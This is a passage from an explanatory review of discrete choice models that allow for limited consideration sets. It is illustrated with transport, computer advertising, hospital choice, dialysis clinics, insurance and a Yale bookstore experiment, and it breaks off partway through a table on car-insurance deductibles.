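The models' predictions agree when few people would choose option 2 even if they considered it. In the last row, half of people do not consider option 2, so at least half must choose option 1, but the penalty model predicts that only 4% do. The penalty is only ln 0.5, or −0.69, so a large enough advantage in utility outweighs it, even though no such advantage would let a traveller without a car drive to work.

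The researchers then measured the effect on estimates of taste. They took trip characteristics from 5,607 observations in a Swiss survey about a proposed high-speed train and simulated choices among that train, the regular train and the car. Travellers considered the car according to the three-hour rule above. For each of five values of ω, they simulated 100 sets of choices and fitted both models. The two-stage model recovered the true parameters. The true coefficients for travel time and cost were both −0.010, but the penalty model's average estimates were −0.007 and −0.008 with the most gradual limit, and −0.009 and −0.010 with the sharpest.

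This test favours the two-stage model, because the researchers used that model to generate the choices. It shows that a penalty is a poor substitute for a random choice set, but people may sometimes behave as the penalty model assumes. For example, a traveller who dislikes long walks may still accept one to reach a much faster train. Bierlaire and colleagues therefore suggest treating the constrained logit as a model of behaviour in its own right, in which people exceed their limits if the benefit is large enough.

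Transport researchers have continued to use penalties, as in *Stated consideration and attribute thresholds in mode choice models* (Capurso, Hess and Dekker, 2021). In a study of travel to an airport, Bergantino, Capurso and colleagues (2019) found that allowing for consideration improved the fit, including on data held back for validation. It also reduced how much public transport's share was forecast to grow if services became faster or more frequent. This matters to an operator deciding whether to pay for extra trains, but the size of the reduction depends on whether a penalty is the right way to represent people who never think of taking the train.

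### How people in Pisa travel

Calastri, Hess and colleagues (2019), in *Mode choice with latent availability and consideration*, modelled both the modes that people had access to and those they considered for a given trip. They used 5,149 trips that 102 people in and around Pisa had recorded with a phone app in 2014. The trips were on foot or by bicycle, scooter, car or bus. Only 54 of the 102 people had said which modes they had access to. The researchers used those answers to predict access to a bicycle, a scooter and a car from a person's sex, age and education, and then averaged over the eight possible combinations of access to the three. They assumed that everyone could walk and took the availability of buses from the network.

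The table compares four assumptions about availability. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit, and the last column shows the estimated amount people would pay to save an hour of driving.

| Modes that each person has | Log-likelihood | Value of an hour by car |
|---|---|---|
| Every mode | −4,208 | €21.4 |
| The stated modes for 54 people, every mode for the rest | −3,549 | €15.4 |
| The stated modes for 54 people, predicted modes for the rest | −3,126 | €14.7 |
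| Predicted modes for everyone | −3,080 | €15.1 |

Allowing for availability greatly improves the fit and lowers the estimated value of time by more than a quarter. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of €8.5 in the first row and about €5 in the others.

The last row is suspicious because the model fits better when the researchers replace what 54 people said about their own access with predictions. This is probably because the model assumes that people of the same age and sex have the same tastes. Someone who owns a bicycle but dislikes cycling will hardly ever cycle, and the model can fit this only by treating her as if she had no bicycle. The researchers acknowledge that the availability groups also capture similarities among one person's choices, which partly explains why the groups improve the fit so much. Some of what the model attributes to availability may therefore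 be taste.

Adding consideration to the model changed the results much less. A person may own a bicycle but not think of using it on a cold day, so the researchers let the probability of considering cycling depend on distance and the weather, and the probability of considering walking depend on distance and whether the trip was for groceries. This brought the log-likelihood from −3,080 to −3,060 and the value of an hour by car to €15.8. One standard measure of fit favoured this larger model, but another, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, favoured a simple rule that nobody considers walking or cycling further than the longest such trip in the data. The larger model's estimates for walking are close to that rule. For trips other than grocery trips, they imply that 87% of people would consider walking 5 km but only about 1% would consider walking 6 km, and the longest walk in the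 data was 4.9 km.

### Journeys with a hundred options

There were only five modes in Pisa, but travel researchers increasingly study whole journeys from door to door. *Beyond the Main Mode* (2026) looks at train trips together with how people get to and from the station. Combining four ways of reaching a station, three departure stations, three arrival stations and three ways of finishing the trip gives 108 options, and four ways of travelling without a train bring the total to 112. These could form about 5 × 10^33 choice sets. Instead of averaging over these sets, the study assumes that travellers considered all 112 options. It limits the stations to three at each end to keep the list realistic but not too long.

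Researchers can also build the list from past choices, such as those recorded in ticketing data. *Consistent Estimation in Logit Models Using Historical Choices as Practical Consideration Set* (Guevara, 2026) proposes using the options each person has chosen before. Guevara argues that two-stage models become unmanageable in large problems such as route choice and need strong assumptions even in small ones. *Choice Sets and Smart Card Data In Public Transport Route Choice Models* (2025) builds lists from the routes passengers were observed to take between each origin and destination. Passengers had used only one route for 66% of these pairs, and the average was 1.61 routes per pair. A logit gives a sole option a probability of 1 whatever people's tastes are, so the pairs with one route can't be used to estimate how passengers weigh travel time against changing trains. More days of data would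 add routes, but a route that passengers considered and always rejected would still be missing.

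## Can something that changes attention but not taste separate the two?

The two-stage models described so far depend heavily on the mathematical forms that analysts assume for consideration and taste. Analysts get better evidence from a consideration shifter, a variable that changes which options people consider but not how much they like them. One example is the notice that the maker of product A mailed to a random half of households. In Manski's formula, the notice changes the probabilities of the choice sets but not what any person would pick from a given set, so any change in A's share must come from people whose sets changed.

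In that example, A's share was 50% among households that got the notice and 30% among the rest. Suppose we also know that the notice raised the proportion considering A from 50% to 90%. It then informed 40 households in every 100, and 20 of those 40 (50%) bought A, compared with 30 of the 50 (60%) that already knew about it. The two groups can differ because people are more likely to have come across things they like. We learn nothing about the tastes of the 10 households that still did not consider A.

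Besides leaving tastes unchanged, the notice must go to households regardless of their tastes. Mailing it at random guarantees this second condition, but firms seldom advertise at random. If the maker had mailed it only to the households keenest on its product, recipients would have bought more than other households even if nobody had opened the envelope.

### Why one shifter is usually not enough

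Analysts rarely know how many people considered a product, so shares of 30% without the notice and 50% with it have more than one explanation. The notice could have raised consideration from 60% to 100% while half of people prefer A, or from 30% to 50% while everyone prefers A. Even if every recipient considered A, the analyst would learn only that half of people prefer it at today's price. To find out how many would still prefer it if it cost £1 more, she needs something that changes A's appeal without changing who considers it.

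In *Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints*, Agarwal and Somaini (2025) show how the two kinds of variable work together. They apply their method to dialysis clinics, which treat people whose kidneys have failed and sometimes turn new patients away. Suppose an area has one clinic. Each patient has a limit on how far she will travel, and the clinic has a caseload limit for each patient, above which it turns her away. She uses the clinic only if the distance and the caseload are both below these limits. The table gives invented figures for the share of patients who use the clinic.

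| Clinic's caseload | Patients living 5 miles away | Patients living 6 miles away |
|---|---|---|
| On target | 50% | 44% |
| One patient above target | 45% | 40% |

At 5 miles, raising the caseload from on target to one patient above lowers the share by 5 percentage points. These patients would travel at least 5 miles, and the clinic would accept them at the lower caseload but not at the higher one. At 6 miles, the share falls by 4 points. So 1% of patients must be people who would travel 5 miles but not 6 and whom the clinic would turn away because of one extra patient.

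Repeating this for every distance and caseload gives the joint distribution of the patients' limits and the clinic's. This distribution would show, for example, whether the clinic tends to accept the people who most want to go there. Agarwal and Somaini extend the argument to many clinics without assuming a particular shape for either distribution. But the data identify the distribution only over the range of distances and caseloads that occur.

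They also prove that the analyst cannot generally recover tastes without a variable that shifts choice sets. If caseload never varied and the clinic always refused the same 30% of patients, those patients would never appear there however close they lived, so the analyst could not learn how far they were willing to travel. Distance must vary for a similar reason. If everyone lived 5 miles away, the analyst could not learn whether the clinic would have accepted the patients who were unwilling to travel that far. Agarwal and Somaini conclude that both kinds of variable are necessary unless the analyst restricts the model in some other way, for instance by assuming a specific process of attention.

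### Advertising for personal computers

The leading American computer makers introduced about 200 new models a year in the late 1990s, so few buyers can have known them all. Goeree (2008), in *Limited Information and Advertising in the US Personal Computer Industry*, used advertising as the consideration shifter. She had quarterly sales and prices from 1996 to 1998 for 723 models made by 15 firms, and advertising spending in each medium. She did not know which advertisements each household saw, but a separate survey gave her the media habits of 13,400 households and the make of any computer they had recently bought. In her model, households that watched a lot of television were more likely to learn of a computer from its television advertising. Price and processor speed affected how much people liked a computer in the model, but not whether they knew about it.

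Goeree estimated a median markup (the gap between price and production cost, as a share of price) of 15% when the model allowed for households not knowing every computer. The estimate fell to 5% when the model assumed that every household knew every computer, because buyers then appeared much more sensitive to the price of each machine. For one line of Compaq Presarios, a 1% price rise reduced estimated sales by 3.5% in the first model and by 29% in the second.

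She explains the difference with a market where three firms sell identical computers, and a different third of buyers knows about each firm's computer. Each firm can charge monopoly prices, but an analyst who assumes full consideration thinks each firm faces two close rivals. In the earlier one-product example, assuming full consideration made buyers look less sensitive to price, but that example had no rival products for the analyst to miscount.

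Reviewers praised Apple's PowerBook G3 as the fastest notebook available, yet it sold little in its few months on the market. Under the full-consideration model, only low unobserved quality could explain those sales, and the estimated markup was about 1%. Goeree's model allowed for the possibility that few people knew about the machine but those who did liked it, and the estimated markup was about 11%.

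She also simulated a 1% rise in the price of every computer. Sales fell by about 4.4% in both models, so the assumption about awareness hardly affected predictions of whether households would buy a computer at all. It mattered for estimates of how strongly the makers competed with one another, which a competition authority would need to know before allowing two of them to merge. The markups of 15% and 5% come from two different models of the same market, so the gap between them does not measure how far prices would fall if everyone became fully informed.

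Advertising may persuade people as well as inform them, as the chocolate study suggested. If so, Goeree's model counts some persuaded buyers as newly informed and overstates how much awareness depends on advertising. She compared her model with one in which everyone knows about every computer and advertising makes people like the advertised ones more. When unobserved quality was left out of the predictions, her model predicted market shares to within 10% for five of the six leading firms, and the alternative did so for three. This is evidence for informing over persuading if advertising does only one of them, but it may well do both. Goeree notes that a model could in theory include both effects, but she would want data that vary enough to separate them. Surveys of what people have heard of, such as those used to study bank advertising, are a more direct check.

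Another problem with the survey of media habits is that people who are about to buy a computer may start reading computer magazines, in which case the reading did not make them aware of computers they would otherwise have missed. Goeree tested for this using differences in the cost of newspapers, magazines and cable television, which should affect what people read and watch but not whether they want a computer. She found no significant evidence of the problem, but the estimated effects of media exposure in this test had standard errors about as large as the effects, or larger, so she could easily have missed it.

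Some of her results also depend on the model's functional form, which is all that separates income's effect on taste from its effect on awareness without advertising. Her estimate that lower-income households would know about 41% of computers without seeing an advertisement is therefore less secure than her findings about advertising. A formal test rejected the model as a whole, which she attributes to the large sample and the model's simplifications.

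### Choosing a hospital for heart surgery

A change in the rules can widen many people's choice sets at once. From 2006, doctors in England had to offer patients five hospitals when referring them for treatment, according to City AM's *From the NHS to Brexit, give people a choice*. Before then they did not have to offer any choice. *Free to choose?* (Gaynor, Propper and Seiler, 2016) uses this reform to study patients having coronary artery bypass surgery. National Health Service (NHS) patients pay nothing for the operation, so they choose hospitals by distance, waiting time and quality of care.

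The researchers estimated their model on 32,714 patients treated at 28 or 29 hospitals. They compared January 2004 to March 2005 with January 2007 to March 2008, leaving out the period in between, when the health service was phasing in the reform and some patients had a choice of only two hospitals. In their model, doctors before the reform shortlisted the hospitals they rated within a certain margin of their favourite, and patients chose from that list. After the reform, patients could choose freely. The researchers can therefore infer patients' tastes from the later choices, and how doctors had restricted patients' options from the difference between the earlier and later choices.

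Gaynor and colleagues estimated that doctors favoured hospitals that were close to the patient and in the same local health area. For patients with less severe conditions, the margin by which a hospital could fall short of the doctor's favourite and still be offered was about zero, so the favourite was the only option. Patients with more severe conditions had some choice. When patients were free to choose, they avoided hospitals with high death rates, especially if their condition was severe.

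LSE's *Free to choose: the impact of healthcare reform* describes how the researchers planned to measure the reform's effect by comparing the choices patients made after it with those the same patients would have made under the old referral patterns. They found that wider choice modestly reduced deaths and made patients substantially better off. Demand also became more responsive to quality, and there was evidence that hospitals improved their care as a result.

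Other things also changed between the two periods, which weakens this shifter. For example, the average wait fell from 114 days in early 2004 to 66 days in early 2008. The model includes waiting times, but it could not separate wider choice from a change in how much patients knew or cared about death rates. If newspapers had started to report more on hospital deaths in 2006, the estimated effect of the reform would have included some of the effect of that reporting.

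Death rates are also an imperfect measure of quality, because good hospitals may attract sicker patients. Gaynor and colleagues corrected for this using the distance from patients' homes to each hospital, assuming that sicker people do not live systematically closer to particular hospitals. The corrected death rates did not differ significantly from the raw ones. Patients still avoided hospitals with high rates, but their estimated response to a typical difference in rates was about 30% weaker.

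It is less clear whose tastes the later choices reveal. *Choice in the presence of experts* (2016) studied planned hospital treatment in which family doctors preselected the options. It found that patients relied on their doctors to judge clinical quality and focused on tangible things such as a hospital's amenities. A patient who picks a hospital with a low death rate may be following their doctor's advice. The reform is still valuable if the advice is good, but it would be a mistake to treat the estimated weight on death rates as the patient's own view of the risk.

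### When dialysis clinics are full

Agarwal and Somaini studied about 550 clinics and more than 40,000 patients who started dialysis in California between 2015 and 2018. Patients typically need three treatments a week, each lasting three to four hours, and each machine can serve only one person at a time. Public insurance covers most of the cost, so clinics with too much demand cannot simply raise their prices and may turn people away instead.

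The choice-set shifter was the number of patients at a clinic on the day someone started dialysis, minus the number expected from the clinic's recent trend. Without this subtraction, busier clinics appeared more likely to accept people, because growing clinics have more patients and also take on more new ones. After the adjustment, each patient above the expected number lengthened the time until the next new patient by about 1.6%, and people travelled further when clinics near their homes were unusually busy. Distance was the taste shifter, since a long journey several times a week makes a clinic less attractive but, by assumption, does not affect whether the clinic accepts the patient.

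The researchers estimated that a patient's first-choice clinic would accept her only 59.1% of the time. A model that ignores refusals makes the largest clinics look the most desirable, but some are large partly because clinics that patients preferred turned them away. It also attributes some of the effect of refusals to differences in taste, as the mixed logit did in the earlier simulations. Adding caseload to utility, as if patients disliked busy clinics, did little to correct the estimates of how many patients would choose each clinic first.

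The model also predicts where patients go when a clinic loses them. A clinic that becomes slightly less attractive loses people who were almost indifferent between it and another clinic, while one that admits fewer people loses some who strongly preferred it. For independent clinics, the predicted share of lost patients who went to one of the two big chains, DaVita and Fresenius, was usually higher when the clinic became less attractive than when it admitted fewer people. An authority reviewing a merger would need both figures, because merged clinics might let quality decline or become more selective about whom they admit.

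But patients might take a high caseload as a sign of quality, or dislike crowded clinics. Agarwal and Somaini reply that their shifter captures short-term changes, while patients choosing a long-term treatment should care about how crowded a clinic usually is. The two are only weakly related, since a clinic's excess caseload in one year has a correlation of just 0.06 with its excess the next. This addresses the concern about a clinic's reputation, but a patient who visits on a busy day could still be put off by the crowd. The assumption about distance could also fail if clinics prefer patients who live nearby, perhaps because these patients miss fewer appointments.

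The estimate of 59.1% is less certain than the evidence that busy clinics turn people away. A clinic's caseload typically varied by about four patients around its target, while the unobserved influences on admission had a standard deviation equivalent to 37 patients. A typical change in caseload would therefore alter the chance of acceptance by less than five percentage points. The theorem needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions, but the estimate assumes a normal distribution to infer the overall rate of refusal from these small changes.

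### When friends change what people consider

Other people's choices can also change which options a person considers. A friend who buys product A may make her aware that it exists, make her want it more, or both. In *Peer Effects in Consideration and Preferences*, Kashaev, Lazzati and Xiao allow for both effects and give conditions under which a sequence of choices can distinguish them.

Suppose that, among people whose friends have not bought A, 40% consider it and half of those buy it, for a share of 20%. Among people whose friends have bought A, the share is 30%. The friends might have raised consideration to 60% without affecting taste, or they might have raised the proportion of considerers who buy A from 50% to 75%. The maker could find out which by giving A away at the checkout, so that nearly everyone who had already considered it would take it. If friends only inform, about 60%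 of people whose friends have bought A would take it, compared with 40% of the rest. If friends only persuade, about 40% of both groups would. The giveaway is the taste shifter here, so the maker must not advertise it in a way that draws new people's attention to A.

Friends also tend to have similar tastes. Someone whose friend bought A may already have been more likely to want it, and an analyst who ignores this will mistake the similarity for influence. If chance decided which friends got A, for example through a lottery for free samples, this problem would not arise.

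## Can price responses alone show what people considered?

Good consideration shifters are hard to find, since even advertising may affect taste. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, propose a method that doesn't need them. It allows a product's price to affect both whether people consider the product and how much they like it. The analyst separates the two effects by comparing how product A's sales respond to product B's price with how B's sales respond to A's price.

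### Why the two responses should match

Suppose everyone considers both A and B, and a pound is worth the same to a person whichever she buys. If B's price rises by 1p, people who only just preferred B switch to A. If A's price rises by 1p instead, people who only just preferred A switch to B. These two groups are about the same size because they are just either side of the point where people are indifferent between A and B.

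The commuters in the earlier example chose the car 50% of the time, the bus 30% and the train 20%. If the bus gets worse by 0.1 units of utility, logit predicts that the car's share will rise by about 1.5 percentage points. If the car gets worse by the same amount, the bus's share also rises by about 1.5 points, even though many more commuters chose the car to begin with. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl call this property Slutsky symmetry, after a similar result about goods that people buy in continuous quantities.

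Symmetry holds whenever the utility of option j is α_j − β × price_j plus a hidden part that does not depend on prices, even if choices do not follow the logit formula. The price sensitivity β can differ from person to person but must be the same for every option that a person compares. The method also works with other characteristics that meet this condition, but some do not. For example, a warranty may be worth more on a more valuable product (Abaluck and Adams 2019, an earlier version of the paper).

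### A default that people leave only when it gets worse

Suppose that people keep their current insurance plan, the default, without looking at any others unless it becomes expensive enough to make them reconsider. Let μ be the proportion who make an active choice among all the plans. It depends on the default's price, p_0, but not on the prices of the rival plans. If a_0 and a_j are the proportions of active choosers who pick the default and rival j, the overall shares are

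s_0 = (1 − μ) + μ × a_0

s_j = μ × a_j

When the rival's price rises, the default gains only active choosers who now like it better. When the default's price rises by the same amount, the rival gains an equal number of active choosers, by symmetry. It also gains some of the people whom the increase prompted to look. The difference between the two responses is therefore the change in μ multiplied by a_j. Dividing it by s_j, which is μ × a_j, removes a_j and leaves the proportional change in μ:

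(∂μ/∂p_0) / μ = (∂s_j/∂p_0 − ∂s_0/∂p_j) / s_j

Here ∂s_j/∂p_0 is the change in the rival's share per dollar increase in the default's price, and ∂s_0/∂p_j is the change in the default's share per dollar increase in the rival's price.

For example, suppose a rival with a 5% share gains 1.2 percentage points when the default's price rises by $100, while the default gains 0.2 points when the rival's price rises by $100. The 1-point difference is a fifth of the rival's share, so the chance of an active choice rises by about 20% for each $100 added to the default's price.

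An equal rise in every price provides another check. If all the plans cost $100 more and everyone considered all of them, nobody would have a reason to switch. In the example, the rival's share would instead rise from 5% to about 6%, because more people would start looking.

### Why the level is harder to find than the change

A 20% rise could take the proportion of active choosers from 10% to 12% or from 50% to 60%. In the first case half of active choosers pick the rival, and in the second only a tenth do. A campaign that got everyone to compare plans would therefore raise the rival's share to 50% in the first case but only 10% in the second, and we cannot tell from the formula which case applies.

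To find the level of μ, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that everyone makes an active choice once the default becomes expensive enough. The analyst can then add up the proportional changes in μ from today's price to that extreme price and work backwards from 100%. But few datasets contain prices that high. If the analyst assumes that μ follows a logit curve, data at two default prices are enough, but the answer then depends on that assumption.

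Suppose μ grows at a rate of 20% per $100 at today's price and 15% per $100 when the default costs $100 more. The table shows three ways to extend these rates to higher prices, all of which fit both observations.

| Assumption about the growth rate of μ | Active choosers at today's price |
|---|---|
| It falls by 5 percentage points with each $100 until it reaches zero | 67% |
| It follows from a logit curve for μ | 57% |
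| It falls by a quarter with each $100 | 50% |

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl suggest testing the assumption about extreme prices by checking whether responses become symmetric when the default is very expensive. This test can disprove the assumption but cannot prove it. If a fifth of people never look at other plans, whatever happens to their own, μ would level off at 80% and responses would still become symmetric. The true proportions would then be four-fifths of those in the first and last rows.

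### A separate probability for each option

In many markets people have no default option, but they may still overlook particular products. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl extend the argument to the earlier model, in which people consider each option j independently with probability φ_j. They let φ_j depend on j's own price but not on other prices. In the simplest version, everyone considers option 0.

If A's price affects who considers A, it affects option 0's sales in two ways. Some people who still consider A switch to option 0 because A now costs more, and others switch because they no longer consider A. Only the first effect has a matching response when option 0's price changes. The second depends on how many of A's buyers would choose option 0 if they did not have A, so the formula becomes

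(∂φ_A/∂p_A) / φ_A = (∂s_0/∂p_A − ∂s_A/∂p_0) / (s_0 − s_0 without A)

Suppose that option 0 has a 40% share and would have 50% if A disappeared. Each £1 added to A's price raises option 0's share by 3 points, but each £1 added to option 0's price raises A's share by only 1 point. Dividing the 2-point difference by −10 points (40 − 50) gives −0.2, so the chance of considering A, φ_A, falls by 20% per £1 added to A's price. The analyst can learn the 50% figure from prices of A so high that nobody buys it, or from markets that do not sell it. As before, the analyst needs either extreme prices or an assumed curve to find the level of φ_A.

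Analysts can also combine the two models. In this hybrid, people sometimes stay with a default without looking, and when they do look, they see only some of the alternatives. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl use it to study Medicare prescription-drug plans.

### Testing the pattern of asymmetry

These models often produce more equations than unknowns, so analysts can test them. In the insurance example, every rival should give the same estimate of how fast μ rises. Suppose a second rival has a 10% share, gains 2.5 points when the default's price rises by $100, and loses 0.5 points to the default when its own price rises by $100. It also gives an estimate of 20%. If it gave 40% instead, and the difference was too large to be chance, the model would be wrong. In the hybrid model, ten options produce 45 comparisons between pairs but only ten unknown rates of change, leaving 35 comparisons to test the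 model. With three options, there are three comparisons and three unknowns, so no test is possible.

Cross-price responses can be asymmetric for reasons other than inattention to whole products. Abaluck and Adams (2017, working-paper version) discuss several. People may react to percentage changes in price, so that an extra $10 matters more on a $50 product than on a $500 one. The asymmetry then depends on the difference between the two prices and disappears when they are equal. People may also attend more closely to the prices of some products than of others. In one model of this kind, the ratio between the two cross-price responses stays constant, whereas in the consideration model it varies with how much business each product takes from the other. Loss aversion, a stronger reaction to price rises than to price cuts, does not cause asymmetry if it is equally strong for every product.

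### The Yale experiment

To test the method, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl ran an experiment in which they controlled which options people could consider. They gave 149 Yale students $25 each and asked them to make 50 choices among ten goods from the university bookstore, for a total of 7,450 choices. Each screen showed a random subset of the goods, usually two to seven. The students had to look at each screen for at least ten seconds and then pick one item. At the end, the researchers drew one of each student's 50 choices at random and gave the student that item plus whatever was left of the $25.

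Prices were random too, and the researchers made each good more likely to appear when its price was higher. They also made goods 1 to 5 appear much less often than the others. They then estimated the students' tastes without using the record of which goods had appeared on each screen, and compared the results with estimates that used it.

| | All ten goods assumed | Sets estimated, maximum likelihood | Sets estimated, indirect inference | True sets used |
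|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of $1 on utility | −0.054 | −0.196 | −0.157 | −0.173 |
| Utility of good 1 compared with good 10 | −1.41 | 1.47 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Effect of $1 on the log-odds of appearing | not in the model | 0.137 | 0.133 | 0.150 |

The researchers set the last figure themselves. Assuming that students chose from all ten goods made them look less than a third as sensitive to price as they were. Expensive goods sold well partly because they appeared on the screen more often. The same assumption made good 1 look much less attractive than good 10, although students slightly preferred good 1 when they saw both. The consideration model corrected both mistakes.

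The two middle columns come from the same model of choice. Maximum likelihood uses the values that make the observed choices most probable, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from asymmetry and how much from the assumed curves. For indirect inference, the researchers first described the data with a flexible model of 119 parameters that allowed asymmetric responses. They then found the consideration model whose simulated choices best matched that description. The match was close enough that they could not reject the consideration model (p = 0.42). They did reject a model in which students considered every good but had a different price sensitivity for each, even though that model also allows some asymmetry.

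The estimates were less accurate for rarely shown goods. In the 2017 version, Abaluck and Adams report that goods 1 to 5 appeared on 18% to 20% of screens, while the maximum-likelihood estimates ranged from 11% to 14%. The model attributed too much of these goods' low sales to absence and offset this by overestimating how much the students liked them. For goods 6 to 10, which appeared on 65% to 70% of screens, the estimates were within about five percentage points of the true rates. Not knowing the sets also made the estimates less precise. The standard error of the price effect was 0.028 with maximum likelihood and 0.004 with the true sets.

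A firm that ignores consideration can also misjudge competition. The researchers calculated how a 1% rise in each good's price would affect sales of every other good. The average effect was 0.09%. The consideration model was off by 0.027 percentage points on average. The full-consideration model with separate price sensitivities was off by 0.080 points, almost as much as the average effect.

The experiment is good evidence that the method works with real tastes, which need not follow a logit, but much weaker evidence that it works with real attention. This is because goods appeared independently of one another and of what each student liked, and their chance of appearing followed the same curve that the researchers later fitted. Abaluck and Adams acknowledge that "the game is rigged" in this respect.

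They also tested the model on Expedia hotel bookings, where nobody had designed the customers' attention to fit it. They used 2,441 searches in which the site had listed hotels in random order. According to the model, a hotel's position affected whether people considered it but not how much they liked it. Fitted to hotels in positions three to ten, the model could predict which ones would gain most from moving to the top two. This supports the model where people scan a list, but a household that ignores its insurance for years may behave differently.

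### Asymmetry without inattention

Price responses can be asymmetric even when everyone considers everything. In *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, Bhattacharya and Martin (2026) show this with a logit example in which the money a person has left is worth more to her if she buys option 1 than if she buys anything else. This might happen if option 1 is a games console, since its owner has games to buy. The utilities are

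U_1 = (1 + λ) × money left + hidden part

U_2 = money left + hidden part

and option 3, buying neither, has the same form as option 2. If q_1 and q_2 are the shares of the first two options, option 1 gains q_1 × q_2 per unit on option 2's price, but option 2 gains (1 + λ) × q_1 × q_2 per unit on option 1's price.

Suppose λ is 0.5, option 1 has a 30% share, option 2 has a 20% share, and prices are measured in pounds. A 10p rise in option 2's price then raises option 1's share by about 0.6 percentage points, while a 10p rise in option 1's price raises option 2's share by about 0.9 points. An analyst who treated option 1 as a default would divide the 0.3-point difference by option 2's 20% share and conclude that a 10p rise in option 1's price makes people 1.5% more likely to look at the alternatives, even though everyone was already looking at them.

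The asymmetry here comes from an income effect, because richer people are more likely to buy option 1. Abaluck and Adams allow for some income effects by comparing responses at the same income and at equal prices. This would not help in the console example, because a pound has a different value with each option even when the prices are equal. Abaluck and Adams accept that large income effects of this kind could make the method's results misleading. An analyst can check for this by testing whether the shares change with income when prices stay the same. The problem should be smaller for a chocolate bar than for a car, which takes up much more of a buyer's income.

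### Inattention without asymmetry

Symmetric responses also do not prove that everyone considered every option. Half of the commuters in the earlier example have no car. If the bus gets worse by 0.1 units, the car gains about 1.5 percentage points among car owners and nothing among the rest, or about 0.75 points overall. If the car gets worse by 0.1 units, the bus gains the same 0.75 points.

Bhattacharya and Martin prove this more generally when there are no income effects. As long as price changes do not alter anyone's consideration set, the responses within each set are symmetric, and so is their average, even if people's sets are related to their tastes. Symmetry therefore does not show that people considered everything. If half of people always ignored the alternatives to their default, there would be no asymmetry at any price, and the formula for μ would give the proportion of active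 choosers as 100%.

Allen (2024), in *Exogenous Consideration and Extended Random Utility*, shows that ordinary price variation can reveal little about consideration when consideration does not respond to price. If an option's share reaches 70% at the most favourable prices in the data, the proportion who consider it could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. The other 30% may not know about it, or they may dislike it so much that no observed discount would persuade them. More extreme prices can raise the lower limit, but they identify the exact proportion only if the discounts have no limit or the share reaches 100%. Bhattacharya and Martin likewise show that a large enough subsidy would reveal how many people consider an option, provided it made the option everyone's favourite and did not itself attract attention.

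### When attention depends on taste

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl make the usual assumption that hidden influences on attention are unrelated to those on taste. In the insurance example, this means that people who start looking when the default's price rises choose the rival as often as people who were already looking. Suppose 10% of people were already looking and half of them picked the rival. The asymmetry of 1 point then implies that another 2% of people started looking, half of whom also picked the rival. But the people who started looking may be unusually keen on the rival, perhaps because they care most about price and the rival is cheap. If all of them picked it, only another 1% of people started looking, and μ actually rose by 10% rather than 20%.

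The test with several rivals would sometimes detect this. If the newly active people favoured the cheap rival over the expensive one, the two rivals would give different estimates of the rise in μ. But if they were more willing to leave the default and chose among the rivals in the same proportions as everyone else, all the estimates would be wrong by the same factor and the model would pass the test.

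Some evidence suggests that choice sets and tastes are related. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) uses repeated choices by the same people to estimate the two together and finds that consumers with different sets also choose differently. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl say that an analyst could relax their assumption only with additional instruments, meaning variables that shift attention or taste separately.

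The way people search can also violate the assumption that each option enters the set independently. Suppose a shopper sorts laptops by price and looks only at the cheapest three. If the third-cheapest becomes more expensive, the fourth-cheapest may replace it in her set, so the price of one laptop determines whether she considers another. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl note that their results do not cover the important case of models like this, in which people consider a fixed number of top-ranked options.

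## What can be learned about tastes without modelling how choice sets form?

The methods described so far need assumptions about how options enter a person's choice set, for example that each one enters independently or that attention is unrelated to taste. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, assume only that everyone's set has a known minimum size. If there are five options and each person's set contains at least three, the one she picks must be among her three favourites. She would pick her fourth favourite only if all three better options were missing, but then her set would contain at most two. This holds whatever determined her set, even if she looked only at things she expected to like.

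### From a minimum size to a range of tastes

Suppose an insurer offers a high, a middle and a low deductible (the part of a claim that the customer pays), and everyone can choose from at least two of the three. Lower deductibles cost more, and people differ only in how risk averse they are. At today's prices, someone with a risk aversion of r is indifferent between the high and the low deductible and prefers the middle one to both. Everyone less risk averse than r then likes the low deductible least, and everyone more risk averse likes the high one least.

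Nobody picks her least favourite option from a set of two or more. So if 30% of customers choose the high deductible, at least 30% must have risk aversion below r. If 20% choose the low one, at least 20% must be above r, which means that between 30% and 80% are below it. Customers who face other prices are indifferent at a different level of risk aversion, so the analyst can find such a range at many levels.

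With N options and a minimum of m, the rule for any group of options K is

share who choose from K ≤ share who have a member of K among their N − m + 1 favourites

The analyst has to check groups of options as well as single options. Suppose that 30% of people have option 1 among their favourites, 40% have option 2, and everyone who has option 1 among their favourites also has option 2. If each option had 25% of sales, each would pass the test on its own. But together they would have 50% of sales, and only 40% of people could have bought either. Barseghyan and colleagues prove that any tastes that pass all these tests could have produced the data, so the method uses all the information available under its assumptions.

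The minimum number of options must be at least two, because a person with one option will choose it whatever their tastes. The analyst can still allow for some people having only one option, known as captive choosers, if she can put a limit on how common they are. If each person has up to a 10% chance of being captive, the range in the example widens to between 22% and 89%.

The range also widens when the minimum is small compared with the number of options, as Barseghyan and colleagues found in simulations with 101 deductibles. Computing the range can also be slow. A mixed logit with 17 options and a minimum of five produced 324,513 inequalities, which took one workstation about 19 hours.

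An analyst who knows more about the sets can learn more about tastes. The same paper describes an approach by Lu, who assumes that each person's set lies between a smallest and a largest set that the analyst knows. In the commuter example, suppose a person can choose the car or the bus, and possibly the train. Adding an option never makes people more likely to choose an existing one, so her chance of taking the bus is between 30% (with the train) and 37.5% (without it).

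### Car-insurance deductibles

Barseghyan and colleagues applied their method to 111,890 households that first bought collision cover from a large American insurer between 1998 and 2007. The insurer offered five deductibles. Most households (65.4%) chose $500, followed by $200 (15.2%), $250 (13.7%), $1,000 (4.6%) and $100 (1.1%). Sales agents may have quoted only some of the five deductibles, and some households may have ruled out $1,000 because they could not have paid it after an accident.

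The researchers estimated each household's chance of a claim from the insurer's records and assumed that households maximised expected utility. They also assumed that each household's consideration set contained at least three deductibles, the highest minimum compatible with the data. The table shows how much a household with average risk aversion would pay to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000. The expected loss is $100, so any payment above that reflects risk aversion. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

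| Further assumption about choice sets | Payment to avoid the risk |
|---|---|
| None | $162 to $407 |
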